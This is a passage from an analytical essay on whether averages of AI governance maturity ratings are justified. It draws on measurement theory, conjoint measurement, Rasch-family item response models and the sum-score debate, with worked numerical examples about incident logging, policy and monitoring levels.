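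They still disagree about what to do when nobody has asked that question. Larroulet Philippi considers the objection that a simple ban, though too strict, might work better in practice than trusting researchers' judgement. He doubts it, because a ban is as cautious as possible in every case and would severely limit research in medicine and the social sciences. The case for caution is stronger for published maturity scores, because the people who choose the numbering often sell the assessment or appear in the ranking, and a company loses little by reporting how many items are at each level instead of an average. It is therefore reasonable to require publishers to justify the spacing between levels before they ask readers to rely on the average.

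## What evidence would justify adding and subtracting

Anyone who relies on an average of maturity ratings needs evidence about the sizes of the steps between levels. Measurement theorists have worked out two methods that could provide it. We can ask people which of two improvements is larger, or we can ask them to rank combinations of levels, such as a strong policy with weak monitoring against a weak policy with strong monitoring. Neither method needs a physical unit, and either can show that no suitable numbers exist.

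### Judging which improvement is larger

*An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (Suppes and Winet, 1955) sets out conditions under which comparisons of differences produce an interval scale. The paper is about utility, meaning how much a person values things, but its theorem holds for any subject matter.

As before, a ≽ b means that a is at least as mature as b. Similarly, ab ≾ cd means that the difference between a and b is no larger than the difference between c and d, ab ≺ cd means that it is strictly smaller, and ~ marks a tie. The letters stand for states of a practice, which include the rubric's levels and anything in between. The table groups the eleven axioms of what Suppes and Winet call a difference structure.

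| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Any two states are comparable, and the comparisons chain | a ≽ b or b ≽ a; if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c |
| Any two differences are comparable, and the comparisons chain | ab ≾ cd or cd ≾ ab; if ab ≾ cd and cd ≾ ef, then ab ≾ ef |
| Direction does not matter | ab ≾ ba |
| Equally mature states are interchangeable | if a ~ b and ac ≾ de, then bc ≾ de |
| A part is smaller than the whole | if b is between a and c, then ab ≺ ac |
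| Smaller parts make a smaller whole | if b is between a and c, e is between d and f, ab ≾ de and bc ≾ ef, then ac ≾ df |
| Every difference has a midpoint | for any a and b, some m has am ~ mb |
| A smaller difference fits inside a larger one | if ab ≺ cd, some e between c and d has ab ≾ ce |
| No difference is infinitely larger than another | if ab ≾ cd and a and b are not tied, a finite number of equal steps, each no larger than ab, leads from c to d |

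If someone's judgements satisfy all of these, there is a function φ that gives each state a number such that

- a ≽ b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b);
- ab ≾ cd exactly when |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ |φ(c) − φ(d)|.

Any other function that does the same equals αφ + β for some positive α, so only the unit and the zero are arbitrary. This makes φ an interval scale, so we can compare the sizes of improvements.

The proof constructs a scale from the judgements. We choose one difference as the unit and use midpoints to divide it into halves, quarters, eighths and so on. We then estimate the size of any other difference by counting how many of these pieces fit into it. As the pieces get smaller, the estimates converge on a single number of units.

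Some of the conditions require no extra evidence. The containment rule for gap scores (a part is smaller than the whole) follows from the order of the levels. The requirement that all differences be comparable is much harder to meet. Stumme and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with job titles in the European Commission, asking whether an adviser is closer to a deputy director-general than a head of group is to a director. Many people would have no answer, and an assessor may likewise be unable to compare two steps in a governance rubric.

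Midpoints are also hard to find. Suppes and Winet point to laboratory experiments in which people adjust a tone until it lies halfway between two others. An assessor can't adjust a practice this way, and would have to describe one halfway between "documented" and "enforced". A fixed list of levels can never satisfy the midpoint axiom, because each midpoint creates two smaller differences that need midpoints of their own. Suppes and Winet concede that the six household appliances in their example are too few, and expect larger sets to come closer to satisfying it. With four or five levels, we can still check whether any numbers fit the judgements, and how much choice the judgements leave among those numbers.

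### An example with four levels

Suppose a rubric has four levels for incident logging:

1. There is no log.
2. There is a written logging procedure.
3. Staff log incidents for every AI system.
4. A team also reviews the log and fixes the causes.

The six upward gaps between these levels form 15 pairs. The containment rule settles nine of them, so we have to ask an assessor about the other six. Suppose she considers the gap from 1 to 2 as large as the gap from 2 to 3, and the gap from 3 to 4 as large as the whole gap from 1 to 3. If the gap from 1 to 2 has size 1, the gap from 2 to 3 also has size 1 and the gap from 3 to 4 has size 2. The levels become 0, 1, 2 and 4, and her other four answers have to agree with these numbers.

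Her two ties fix the spacing completely, apart from the unit and the zero. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies when such ties are sufficient for larger sets of ordered objects. Real assessors will seldom report exact ties, and a rougher answer leaves many numberings open, but it can still decide a comparison. Suppose she says only that the last step is larger than the first two combined. Company A has two business units, one at level 1 and one at level 4, while both of company B's units are at level 3. With the usual numbering, B has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.5. But A's total minus B's equals the last step minus the sum of the first two, which is positive under every numbering that fits her judgement, so anyone who accepts that judgement should put A ahead.

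Another assessor might consider the move from 1 to 2 larger than the move from 3 to 4, but the move from 1 to 3 smaller than the move from 2 to 4. No numbers assigned to the levels can represent both answers. Both longer moves include the step from 2 to 3, so if the move from 1 to 2 is larger than the move from 3 to 4, the move from 1 to 3 must also be larger than the move from 2 to 4. Perhaps the assessor was thinking of effort when answering one question and of prevented harm when answering the other. We could ask both questions again, naming the same purpose for each. If the answers still conflict, we have no basis for subtracting that assessor's ratings.

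Suppes and Winet also suggest ways to infer the comparisons from choices. In their example, a housewife receives a toaster and a floor waxer, and may exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The exchange she makes shows which gain is larger for her. We could offer a risk manager a free upgrade of either one business unit from level 1 to 2 or another from level 3 to 4. The method works only if the benefit of upgrading one unit doesn't depend on the level of the other. Suppes and Winet make the same assumption about the appliances, and note that an experiment could test it.

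### Ranking combinations of levels

The other method starts from the independence assumption. Nobody can lay two feelings or two abilities end to end like rods. Luce and Suppes write in *Representational Measurement Theory* that by the 1940s a number of physicists and philosophers of physics had concluded that psychologists had no adequate basis for measurement. Luce and Suppes agree that the classical physical methods mostly did not suit psychology, but reject the conclusion that nothing else could work.

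In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey published an alternative, additive conjoint measurement, a version of which the economist Gérard Debreu had found in 1960. The method requires only a ranking of combinations of component levels. If the ranking has a certain pattern, we can assign numbers to each component's levels so that their sums reproduce the ranking.

A hypothetical rubric has three policy levels (nothing written, written rules, enforced rules) and three monitoring levels (none, yearly checks, continuous). A panel ranks the nine combinations from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

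| | Monitoring 1 | Monitoring 2 | Monitoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Policy 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Policy 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The ranking has to pass two tests before anyone can add policy and monitoring scores.

Independence requires the policy levels to have the same order at every monitoring level, and the monitoring levels to have the same order at every policy level. If (a, x) ≽ (b, x) for one monitoring level x, then (a, w) ≽ (b, w) must hold for every monitoring level w, and the same condition applies with policy and monitoring swapped. Here the ranks increase along every row and down every column, so the ranking satisfies independence.

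Double cancellation concerns trade-offs. If (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x). To see why addition requires this, write f for the policy numbers and g for the monitoring numbers. The two conditions become

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y)

When we add them, f(b) and g(y) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x).

In the table, "policy 1, monitoring 2" ranks above "policy 2, monitoring 1" (3 against 2), so the first step in monitoring counts for more than the first step in policy. "Policy 2, monitoring 3" ranks above "policy 3, monitoring 2" (8 against 7), so the second step in monitoring also counts for more than the second step in policy. Both monitoring steps together must then count for more than both policy steps. They do, because "policy 1, monitoring 3" ranks above "policy 3, monitoring 1" (6 against 4).

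The ranking passes, and the numbers 0, 2, 4 for policy and 0, 3, 6 for monitoring reproduce it. One step in monitoring is worth one and a half steps in policy, so the weight that designers would otherwise choose by hand comes from the panel's judgements. But 0, 4, 7 for policy and 0, 5, 11 for monitoring also reproduce the ranking, with unequal steps within each domain. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines when a finite set of combinations rules out such alternatives. The full theorem rules them out by assuming levels fine enough that a change in one domain can always be matched exactly by a change in the other. The numbers are then unique except for a common unit and a separate zero for each domain. Steps, but not levels, can therefore be compared between policy and monitoring, and an average needs only comparable steps.

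### Two ways to fail

Suppose the panel exchanges two ranks, so that "policy 1, monitoring 3" gets 4 and "policy 3, monitoring 1" gets 6. The ranks still increase along every row and down every column, so independence holds. Each monitoring step still beats the matching policy step, but both policy steps together now beat both monitoring steps. No set of policy and monitoring scores can be added to reproduce this ranking. The panel could still have a good reason for it, for example that continuous alerts achieve little when no rule assigns anyone to respond to them.

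Independence fails in a simpler case. Suppose companies with no written policy have no inventory of their AI systems, and the panel considers monitoring worthless without an inventory because nobody knows what to monitor. The panel then ranks all three combinations in the policy 1 row equally. Monitoring levels 1 and 3 would need the same number to fit that row but different numbers to fit the rows below. One remedy is to make the inventory an entry requirement, report companies without one separately, and test whether addition works for the rest.

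Domains can interact in practice and still meet the requirements of conjoint measurement, provided some relabelling of the outcomes removes the interaction. Suppose the value of a combination is a policy number multiplied by a monitoring number, so that better policy makes monitoring more useful. If all the numbers are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the ranking passes both tests. This fails if a combination is worth zero, because zero has no logarithm.

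Maturity models usually have more than two domains. The theorem for three or more domains replaces double cancellation with a broader independence condition, which requires that the trade-off between any two domains not depend on the levels of the others. This helps because nobody could rank every combination of levels. The model by Dotan and colleagues scores nine topics from 1 to 5, which allows 1,953,125 combinations.

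### What such a scale would measure

The numbers represent the assessors' answers to the question they were asked. The scale measures judged risk reduction if we asked which combination would prevent more harm, and judged acceptability to regulators if we asked which one a regulator would prefer. "Which is more mature?" is vaguer than either question because it leaves each assessor to decide what counts. The axioms require only consistency, so a panel could pass every test and still be wrong about which practices prevent incidents. If enough companies shared their incident records, those records could replace the panel's ranking.

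The scale also belongs to particular people. Suppes and Winet define their relations for one individual at one time, and pooling several people's answers can create a conflict that none of them has. Suppose three assessors compare the steps in the policy and monitoring table:

| Assessor | Larger first step | Larger second step | Larger over both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | monitoring | monitoring | monitoring |
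| 2 | monitoring | policy | policy |
| 3 | policy | monitoring | policy |

Each assessor is consistent. Assessor 2, for instance, thinks that policy's advantage on the second step outweighs its disadvantage on the first. Yet a majority favours monitoring on each step separately and policy on the two steps together, which violates double cancellation. We should therefore test each assessor's answers before combining them, and publish a scale with a description of who supplied the judgements and what they thought they were comparing.

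### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that most researchers in his discipline assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities, assign numbers to them and proceed to the statistics without testing that assumption. Whether an attribute has the structure of a quantity is an empirical question. Conjoint measurement makes the omission harder to excuse, because it provides a test even for attributes that cannot be physically combined the way lengths can, by laying rods end to end.

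In 1860 the physicist Gustav Fechner proposed to measure sensation by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that a person can reliably detect, and he treated these as equal steps. Luce and Suppes object that he offered no empirical justification for doing so. They also leave ability and achievement testing out of their account of representational measurement, because testers count correct answers and adjust the counts to a normal distribution without stating any axioms. Averaging maturity levels numbered 1 to 5 requires the same assumption of equal steps, with less reason than Fechner had, because the levels are not separated by just noticeable differences.

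The textbook chapter *Measurement Theory* reports the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma's view that taking the objection seriously would require major changes in psychology and could slow its research considerably. The chapter responds that slower research might be worthwhile if it put later measurement on a better foundation. Delay is a weaker reason to set the objection aside for maturity scores, because publishing them without averages would not hold up any research.

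Larroulet Philippi's better reply is that, in practice, evidence about a scale accumulates gradually. The representational theory obscures this because it has axioms for ordinal scales and for interval scales but little in between, so it looks as though we must know either everything about spacing or nothing. He quotes the statisticians Abelson and Tukey, who wrote in 1959 that researchers without a full metric ordinarily have "something more than rank-order information". The assessor who knew only that the last step in incident logging outweighs the first two had information of this kind. Michell is right that somebody has to produce the evidence, but it can be useful long before it satisfies eleven axioms.

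### Testing the axioms with imperfect judgements

The axioms must hold without exception, but assessors make mistakes, so if a panel's answers violate double cancellation, we need to know whether the violation is larger than chance would produce. Suppose 20 assessors make the deciding comparison and 11 choose the answer that violates the axiom. If assessors in general were evenly split, 11 or more out of 20 would choose that answer about 41% of the time, so the result is no evidence against additivity. If 18 chose it, chance would be a poor explanation, because an even split would produce 18 or more in only about one in 5,000 samples.

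A real test involves many comparisons at once. Since 2001 the statistician George Karabatsos and colleagues have developed Bayesian methods for this, and in 2009 Clintin Davis-Stober published a method based on conventional significance tests. Both test whether the observed answers are compatible with underlying probabilities that obey the axioms. Some researchers regard the Rasch model, a statistical model of test answers, as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error, but others dispute this.

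How the questions are presented may affect the errors. In sensory experiments, people hear or see one of several signals and must identify it. Luce and Suppes report that the estimated spread in how people perceive a signal is about three times as large with seven possible signals as with two, even when neighbouring signals are equally easy to tell apart. An assessor who sees 25 combinations at once might likewise be less consistent than one who sees two.

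The test is also easy to pass when the table is small. If higher levels are always better and there are no ties, a panel can rank the nine combinations in a three-by-three table in 42 ways. Double cancellation rules out only six of these, and additive numbers exist for each of the other 36, so a panel that chose among the 42 at random would pass 86% of the time. Larger tables are more demanding. Once independence holds, a four-by-four table contains 16 separate tests of double cancellation, and a five-by-five table contains 100.

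Psychologists have applied conjoint measurement less often than its inventors might have hoped, partly because of the mathematics and noisy data. There appears to be no published test of either a difference structure or additivity for any AI governance maturity model. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* divided 100 points among its components, a method that produces weights whether or not addition is appropriate.

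Some designers already seem to doubt that independence holds. Telukunta and colleagues give the weakest layer the most weight, and the healthcare model for AI agents requires an organisation to pass a threshold on every indicator. The second rule violates independence, because improving one indicator does not change the result while another is below the threshold. It is easy to check whether assessors' judgements follow the same pattern for a pair of domains, because with three levels each there are 36 pairs of combinations to compare, and only nine require a trade-off. Monitoring and system inventories would be a good first pair, since there is a specific reason to expect addition to fail for them.

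## Item response models of maturity

Item response models, which psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires, use ratings that assessors have already given, whereas conjoint measurement needs a panel to rank combinations of levels. The models treat maturity as a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that raises the chance of a high rating on every item. They use the pattern of ratings to estimate where each organisation and each level lies on that trait. If a model describes the ratings correctly, its estimates show the relative sizes of the steps between levels.

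Most of these models assume that a single trait accounts for the ratings on all items, and that an organisation with more of the trait is never less likely to reach a given level. They also assume local independence, which means that among organisations with the same amount of the trait, a high rating on one item does not make a high rating on another more likely.

### Practices that are either in place or absent

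The simplest model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, is for items with two possible answers. Write θ for an organisation's trait value and δ for the difficulty of a practice. The probability that the organisation has the practice is

P(yes) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

If θ equals δ, the probability is 50%. Each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of a yes by e, about 2.7, whatever the practice. Suppose keeping an incident log has a difficulty of −1 and hiring outside testers has a difficulty of 1. An organisation with θ = 0 has a 73% chance of keeping a log and a 27% chance of hiring outside testers. For an organisation with θ = 1, the chances are 88% and 50%.

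Software estimates θ and δ, which nobody observes directly, by finding the values that make the answers from all the organisations most probable. A practice that few organisations have gets a high difficulty, and an organisation with many practices gets a high trait value. Adding the same number to every θ and every δ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, often the average difficulty.

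An item response model helps when organisations answer different questions. In the model by Dotan and colleagues, assessors leave out statements about stages that a system has not reached, which can distort an average. Suppose assessors ask company A about ten practices of difficulty −1 and it has seven, while they ask company B about ten practices of difficulty 1 and it has five. A has the higher share, 70% against 50%, but the Rasch model estimates A's maturity at about −0.15 and B's at 1, because B's practices are harder.

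### Levels with unequal steps

The partial credit model extends the Rasch model to items with more than two levels. It applies the Rasch formula to each pair of neighbouring levels. Among organisations at level 2 or level 3, for example, the chance of being at level 3 depends on θ minus the difficulty of that step. If x is the number of steps an organisation has climbed, so that level 1 counts as 0, the probability of each level is

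P(x) = e^(xθ − δ₁ − … − δₓ) / (the sum of this expression over all levels)

The expression equals 1 when x = 0. Suppose monitoring after release is a five-level item whose four steps have difficulties of −3, −2, −1 and 3.

| Level | Trait values at which it is the likeliest rating | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −3 | |
| 2 | −3 to −2 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −2 to −1 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −1 to 3 | 1 |
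| 5 | above 3 | |

Going from the middle of level 2 to the middle of level 3 takes 1 unit, which multiplies the odds of each further step by 2.7. Going from the middle of level 3 to the middle of level 4 takes 2.5 units, which multiplies those odds by 12. A dashboard would show both as a rise of one level. The fitted model can compare these two rises, but the containment rule can't, because neither range contains the other.

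A single rating is still a poor guide to how much a company has changed. A company could go from level 3 to level 4 by moving from −1.1 to −0.9 on the latent scale, and then improve by another 3.8 units without leaving level 4.

The graded response model divides the levels differently. Instead of comparing neighbours, it compares everything at or above a level with everything below it:

P(x or higher) = e^(α(θ − λₓ)) / (1 + e^(α(θ − λₓ)))

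Here λₓ is the threshold at which an organisation has an even chance of having climbed at least x steps. The probability of having climbed exactly x steps is P(x or higher) minus P(x + 1 or higher). The slope α, which can differ between items, determines how sharply an item separates organisations just below a threshold from those just above it.

### What the total reveals about the trait

Under the partial credit model, and therefore under the Rasch model, the sum of the ratings contains all the information the ratings give about the trait θ. The probability of an organisation's pattern of ratings is the product of the probabilities of its ratings on each item. The numerators multiply to e^(tθ), where t is the total number of steps climbed, times a factor that depends on the difficulties but not on θ. The denominators are the same for every pattern. θ therefore cancels from the ratio of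 the probabilities of any two patterns with the same total, so knowing which items the points came from adds no information about the trait.

For example, if an organisation has only one of the two practices above, the odds are 7.4 to 1 that it has the log rather than the outside testers. Those odds are the same for mature and immature organisations. The model therefore gives an organisation with only the testers the same trait value as one with only the log, and attributes the unusual pattern to chance. If unusual patterns are common, the model fits badly and we should not use it.

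However, equal differences between totals need not be equal differences on the trait. If ten practices all have a difficulty of 0, the trait estimate for an organisation with r of them is log(r / (10 − r)). Going from five practices to six adds 0.41, while going from eight to nine adds 0.81. For an organisation with all ten, the estimate is infinite, because no practice was hard enough to set an upper limit on its maturity. So even where the total is the right summary, subtracting totals can rank improvements in the wrong order.

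Under the graded response model, organisations with a higher total are not guaranteed to have a higher trait value on average. Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues (1997), in *Stochastic ordering using the latent trait and the sum score*, show that, among the common models for items with several levels, only the partial credit model and its special cases provide this guarantee.

Their counterexample for the graded response model has two items, each scored from 0 to 3. The first item's thresholds almost coincide, at −0.04, 0 and 0.04, so nearly everyone scores 0 or 3 on it. The second item's thresholds are far apart, at about −0.7, 0.7 and 4.6. A total of 3 nearly always comes from a 3 on the first item and a 0 on the second, and a total of 2 from a 0 on the first and a 2 on the second. If the trait follows a standard normal distribution, 54% of those with a total of 2 have an above-average trait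 level, compared with only 46% of those with a total of 3. This is because scoring 3 on the first item requires little more than passing a threshold at 0, while scoring 2 on the second requires passing one at 0.7.

A maturity item could behave like this if, for instance, companies get written procedures, enforcement and monitoring at once by buying a single product. But Hemker and colleagues stress that their examples use extreme values. They recommend checking the order in the fitted model before using totals or cut-offs.

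In later simulations, reported in *Stochastic Ordering Of the Latent Trait by the Sum Score*, van der Ark (2005) found that in ordinary cases the total can safely be used to order people under most of the models that do not guarantee a correct order. Van der Ark and Bergsma (2010) then proved in *A note on stochastic ordering of the latent trait* that a weaker guarantee holds for a broad class of models. If we split organisations at any total, the group above the split has the higher average trait value. A pass mark can therefore separate a group that is stronger on average from a weaker one, even if two neighbouring totals are in the wrong order.

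For yes-or-no items, the three assumptions are enough for the full guarantee, whatever the shape of the curves. Splitting a five-level item into four yes-or-no questions does not provide that guarantee, because the answers would depend on one another and break local independence.

### The recent dispute over sum scores

These results are central to a recent argument among psychometricians, some of whom want to replace totals with trait estimates. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) defended the total in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*. They simulated yes-or-no answers from people whose true trait values they knew, then checked whether the total or a model-based estimate correlated more closely with those values. In many of their set-ups, the total did better in most samples, especially when the curves in the fitted model had the wrong shape. A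 model has to estimate every difficulty and slope from the data, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the model's advantages.

McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, had no major disagreement with the mathematics but asked whether sum scores would improve how researchers work in practice. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom answered in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (2024) that better teaching and outreach might lead researchers to fit item response models before they rely on scores.

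Sijtsma and colleagues defend the total score more narrowly than their title suggests. They justify using it to put people in order, which does not support interpreting the size of a 0.4 gap between two maturity averages. Their justification from item response theory also depends on the model fitting the data, and publishers of maturity scores rarely check whether it does.

### When practices arrive in a different order

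Rasch analysis can also test a maturity model's levels. If level 2 practices really come before level 3 practices, they should have lower difficulties.

In the late 1980s, Watts Humphrey and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute sorted software practices into five levels, in a framework that became the Capability Maturity Model. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) describes how Drehmer and Dekleva tested that order in 1993 with a Rasch analysis of yes-or-no answers. The answers did not support the original levels, so Drehmer and Dekleva derived new ones. The table shows how many of the 22 practices in the first five new levels came from each of Humphrey's levels.

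| New level | Originally level 2 | Originally level 3 | Originally level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Reviews of designs and code, originally at level 3, were among the easiest practices. A formal procedure for estimating the size of software, originally at level 2, came two levels later in the new order. The table partly supports the original order, which Drehmer and Dekleva called "arbitrary". Practices from level 4 tend to come later, but levels 2 and 3 overlap heavily. The first two new levels contain six of the eight practices from level 2, four of the seven from level 3 and one of the seven from level 4.

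Dekleva and Drehmer returned to the subject in *Measuring Software Engineering Evolution* (1997), using data from an extended study of software maintenance. They found that the answers about Humphrey's key practices fitted the Rasch model, and used the model to describe how likely each practice is at any stage of an organisation's development. The two findings are compatible, because practices can lie along a single trait in a different order from the rubric's.

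A practice's difficulty only measures how rare the practice is. El Emam and Goldenson point out that the data came from both successful and unsuccessful organisations, so the empirical order could just as well be a path to failure. For example, many companies might publish AI principles before they list their AI systems. Publishing principles would then have a lower difficulty, but that wouldn't make it the right place to start.

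Once a maturity model is well known, the test also becomes circular. El Emam and Goldenson mention an unpublished study of ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for assessing software processes, which found that organisations followed the prescribed order. But these organisations were taking part in trials of the standard, so they had a reason to follow it, and their assessors may have expected them to. Companies that build their AI governance from the NIST framework could confirm a rubric based on that framework in the same way.

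Competing maturity rubrics can be compared directly in agile software development, where teams release work in short cycles. *Understanding the order of agile practice introduction* found 12 maturity models that assign agile practices to levels, with little agreement on when teams should introduce each practice. At most one of the models' sequences can match the order in which teams actually adopt the practices.

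Some designers therefore derive the levels from data. Lahrmann and colleagues object that many maturity models come from arbitrary design methods. In *Inductive Design of Maturity Models* (2011), they propose combining Rasch analysis, which gives each practice a position on the trait, with cluster analysis, which groups practices with neighbouring positions into levels. This method orders the practices by evidence instead of the designer's opinion, but the levels then depend on which organisations were in the sample.

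The scoring method can also matter. *Whose Maturity Is It Anyway?* (Lasrado, Vatrapu and Mukkamala, 2017) scored one data set on companies' use of social media by five methods (additive, variance, cluster, minimum constraint and Rasch) to see how the method and the measurement scale affect the resulting maturity stages. Additive and Rasch scoring give the same order when every organisation answers every item, because the Rasch estimate depends only on the total. They can still put an organisation in different stages, because they space the totals differently.

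No one appears to have published an item response analysis of an AI governance maturity model as of late 2026. McKinsey's survey of about 500 organisations is large enough for one, but McKinsey has not published the answers to individual questions.

### Strict and lenient assessors

The models so far attribute every rating to the organisation and the item, but the assessor also affects it. The many-facet Rasch model adds a term for how severe each assessor is. For organisation θ, item i and assessor r,

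log-odds of level k rather than level k − 1 = θ − δᵢ − ρᵣ − τₖ

where ρ is the assessor's severity and τ is the extra difficulty of the step to level k. An organisation at 1 with an assessor of severity 1 has the same chance of each rating as an organisation at 0 with an assessor of severity 0.

We can tell these cases apart only if the assessors rate some of the same organisations. Suppose one assessor rates only banks and another only retailers. If we add 1 to the severity of the banks' assessor and 1 to every bank's trait value, all the probabilities stay the same. So we cannot tell from the ratings whether the banks are more mature or their assessor is more lenient. If both assessors rate a few of the same companies, we can estimate the difference in their severity from those ratings.

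The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) faces this problem on a much larger scale. It asks thousands of experts to rate countries on ordered scales, for example on how independent the courts are, and most of them know only one or a few countries well. Its model is close to the graded response model, but the thresholds belong to experts instead of items:

P(expert r gives level k or lower) = Φ(γᵣₖ − βᵣz)

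Here z is the country's position on the trait in a given year, γᵣₖ is the point where expert r stops giving level k and starts giving the next level, βᵣ measures how closely the expert's ratings follow the trait, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a country is at 0.5 and two experts both have β = 1. One starts giving level 3 at 0 and the other at 1. The first has a 69% chance of giving level 3 or higher and the second has a 31% chance, even though they agree about the facts.

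To estimate the thresholds, V-Dem asks some experts to rate countries besides their main one. This technique, called bridging, links groups of experts who would otherwise have no case in common. V-Dem also asks experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries. Because everyone reads the same description, different ratings suggest different thresholds rather than different knowledge. The model also assumes that experts on the same country have similar thresholds, which makes the estimates more stable for experts who rated few cases. V-Dem publishes its estimates with uncertainty intervals, along with versions converted back to the original levels.

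AI governance assessors could use vignettes too, with little extra work. Each assessor would rate the same five invented companies before starting on real ones. One might be a bank that logs every incident but never reviews the log. If assessors in banking gave it a 2 and assessors in retail gave it a 3, the difference would reveal the kind of bias that Larroulet Philippi warns about. The method assumes that people apply the same standards to invented and real cases. V-Dem's model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings depart from the common pattern, which would be a mistake if one of them knew about a failure that the others had missed.

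### Practices that make up maturity

Item response models assume that an underlying trait influences the ratings. But governance practices may instead define maturity, as rent, food and transport costs make up the cost of living. In that case, a company that hires outside testers becomes more mature because testing is part of what we mean by maturity, even if no earlier rise in an underlying trait made the hiring more likely.

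Brandstätter (2021) argues for this view in *Enterprise Risk Management Maturity Assessment*, a master's thesis on how companies manage risk as a whole. For example, one requirement might be to use risk information in financial decisions and another to use it in operational decisions. A company needs both, and neither comes before the other. Brandstätter warns that researchers who calibrate such a scale statistically may drop parts that matter in theory to get better statistical results.

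Suppose the ability to shut down a failing AI system is as common among companies with few other governance practices as among companies with many. This item would fit badly in a Rasch analysis, because companies with more of the trait are no more likely to have the ability, and an analyst might remove it. The remaining items would fit better, but the scale would leave out a practice that could prevent the worst accidents. If practices define maturity, a weak correlation between them is not a reason to remove one.

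Brandstätter also concludes that strength on one component should not make up for weakness on another, and prefers rules that set a minimum level for each. This conclusion follows if every component is essential. If some are only useful additions, adding their scores together may be reasonable, but the justification would have to be what the practices achieve, not a latent trait.

Practices can also cause one another. A list of AI systems makes monitoring possible, and monitoring produces incidents to log. Sijtsma and colleagues discuss the same pattern in depression, where insomnia can lead to fatigue and poor concentration. They suggest that in such cases a total can serve as an index of the whole system's state, like a stock market index. They simulated 500 networks of ten connected parts and found that the total from one occasion ordered the networks' expected states about as well as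 totals order a latent trait. They call this result tentative, and it again concerns only order.

A total that defines a quantity can be tested too. *The Sum Score Model* (Schuberth, Schamberger and colleagues, 2025) shows how to specify and test equally weighted composites in structural equation models, which describe relations among several variables. With incident records from enough companies, researchers could test whether the total predicts incidents as well as the separate ratings do. If only the monitoring item predicted incidents, adding the other items to it would obscure that relationship.

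For AI governance, which of the two views fits depends on the question. An investor who wants to know whether a company's management is disciplined can treat the practices as signs of discipline, so one missing practice matters little. A regulator who wants to know whether people are protected should treat the practices as parts of that protection.

### Small samples, several traits and different sectors

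Even where practices reflect a trait, most published AI assessments cover too few organisations to estimate it. SaferAI scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, each with seven possible scores. A partial credit model would have to estimate six step difficulties per criterion, or 390 in all, from 780 scores. On 64 of the criteria no company scored 100%, so the data contain almost no information about how difficult the last step is.

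A yes-or-no practice requires estimating only one difficulty, but 12 companies are too few to do even that precisely. If six of them have the practice, the 95% interval for the difficulty would extend at least 1.1 units either way, even if we knew every company's trait value exactly. The odds of having the practice could therefore be about three times higher or lower than estimated. With 500 organisations, the margin would be about 0.2 units.

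The rating scale model, a special case of the partial credit model, reduces the number of unknowns by giving every item the same spacing between steps. For SaferAI's criteria, we would then estimate 65 positions and one shared set of steps. But this assumes that the step from "partially" to "moderately" addressed is the same size on every criterion, which is part of what we wanted to learn from the data.

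Evidence from software counts against the assumption of a single trait. El Emam and Goldenson review studies that looked for groups of practices that rise and fall together. Curtis found seven such groups, including planning, quality assurance and training. Data that Clark collected from 50 organisations on 13 areas of practice yielded three, and subcontractor management was almost unrelated to the other areas. El Emam found two in the capability scale of ISO/IEC 15504, one covering its first three levels and the other covering levels 4 and 5. All these studies found more than one dimension in software process capability, but the dimensions differed from study to study.

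If the top levels measure something different from the bottom ones, a company that moves from level 3 to level 4 has not moved further along the same line. Other maturity models probably measure several traits too, because their content is so varied. Sprengel and Ulrich's *When One Size Does Not Fit All* reviewed 47 studies of digital maturity models and sorted their 977 indicators into nine dimensions. Fitting a separate item response model to each domain would be safer than fitting one to everything, though it leaves fewer items for each estimate.

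An item's difficulty can also differ between sectors. Banks have long had to document their procedures for regulators, so written AI procedures might have a difficulty of −1 for banks and 1 for startups. A bank at 0 on the trait would then have a 73% probability of having such procedures, and a startup at 0 would have a 27% probability. A rubric with many such items would rank banks above equally mature startups. Analysts can detect the problem by comparing organisations from different sectors that have similar results on the other items, provided those items do not favour the same sector.

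### What a good fit does not settle

Suppose all these problems were solved and a Rasch model fitted the ratings well. According to *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, the analysis would then reveal the actual spacing of the rating categories, and the log-odds unit would provide a ratio scale for differences. If so, we could subtract trait values but not the original levels.

The objection is the one behind Bond and Lang's attack on happiness research: we can stretch the trait scale and adjust the curves to match, without changing any probability. Replace each θ by ξ = e^θ and each δ by ε = e^δ. The Rasch formula becomes

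P(yes) = ξ / (ξ + ε)

If we replace each organisation's maturity value with its exponential and adjust the model's curves to match, every organisation keeps the same probability of having each practice, so the two versions fit any set of ratings equally well. But organisations at 0, 1 and 2 on the original scale are now at about 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The improvements from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 were equal on the original scale, but on the new one the second is about 2.7 times the first. Any other strictly increasing transformation would fit equally well too, with suitable curves.

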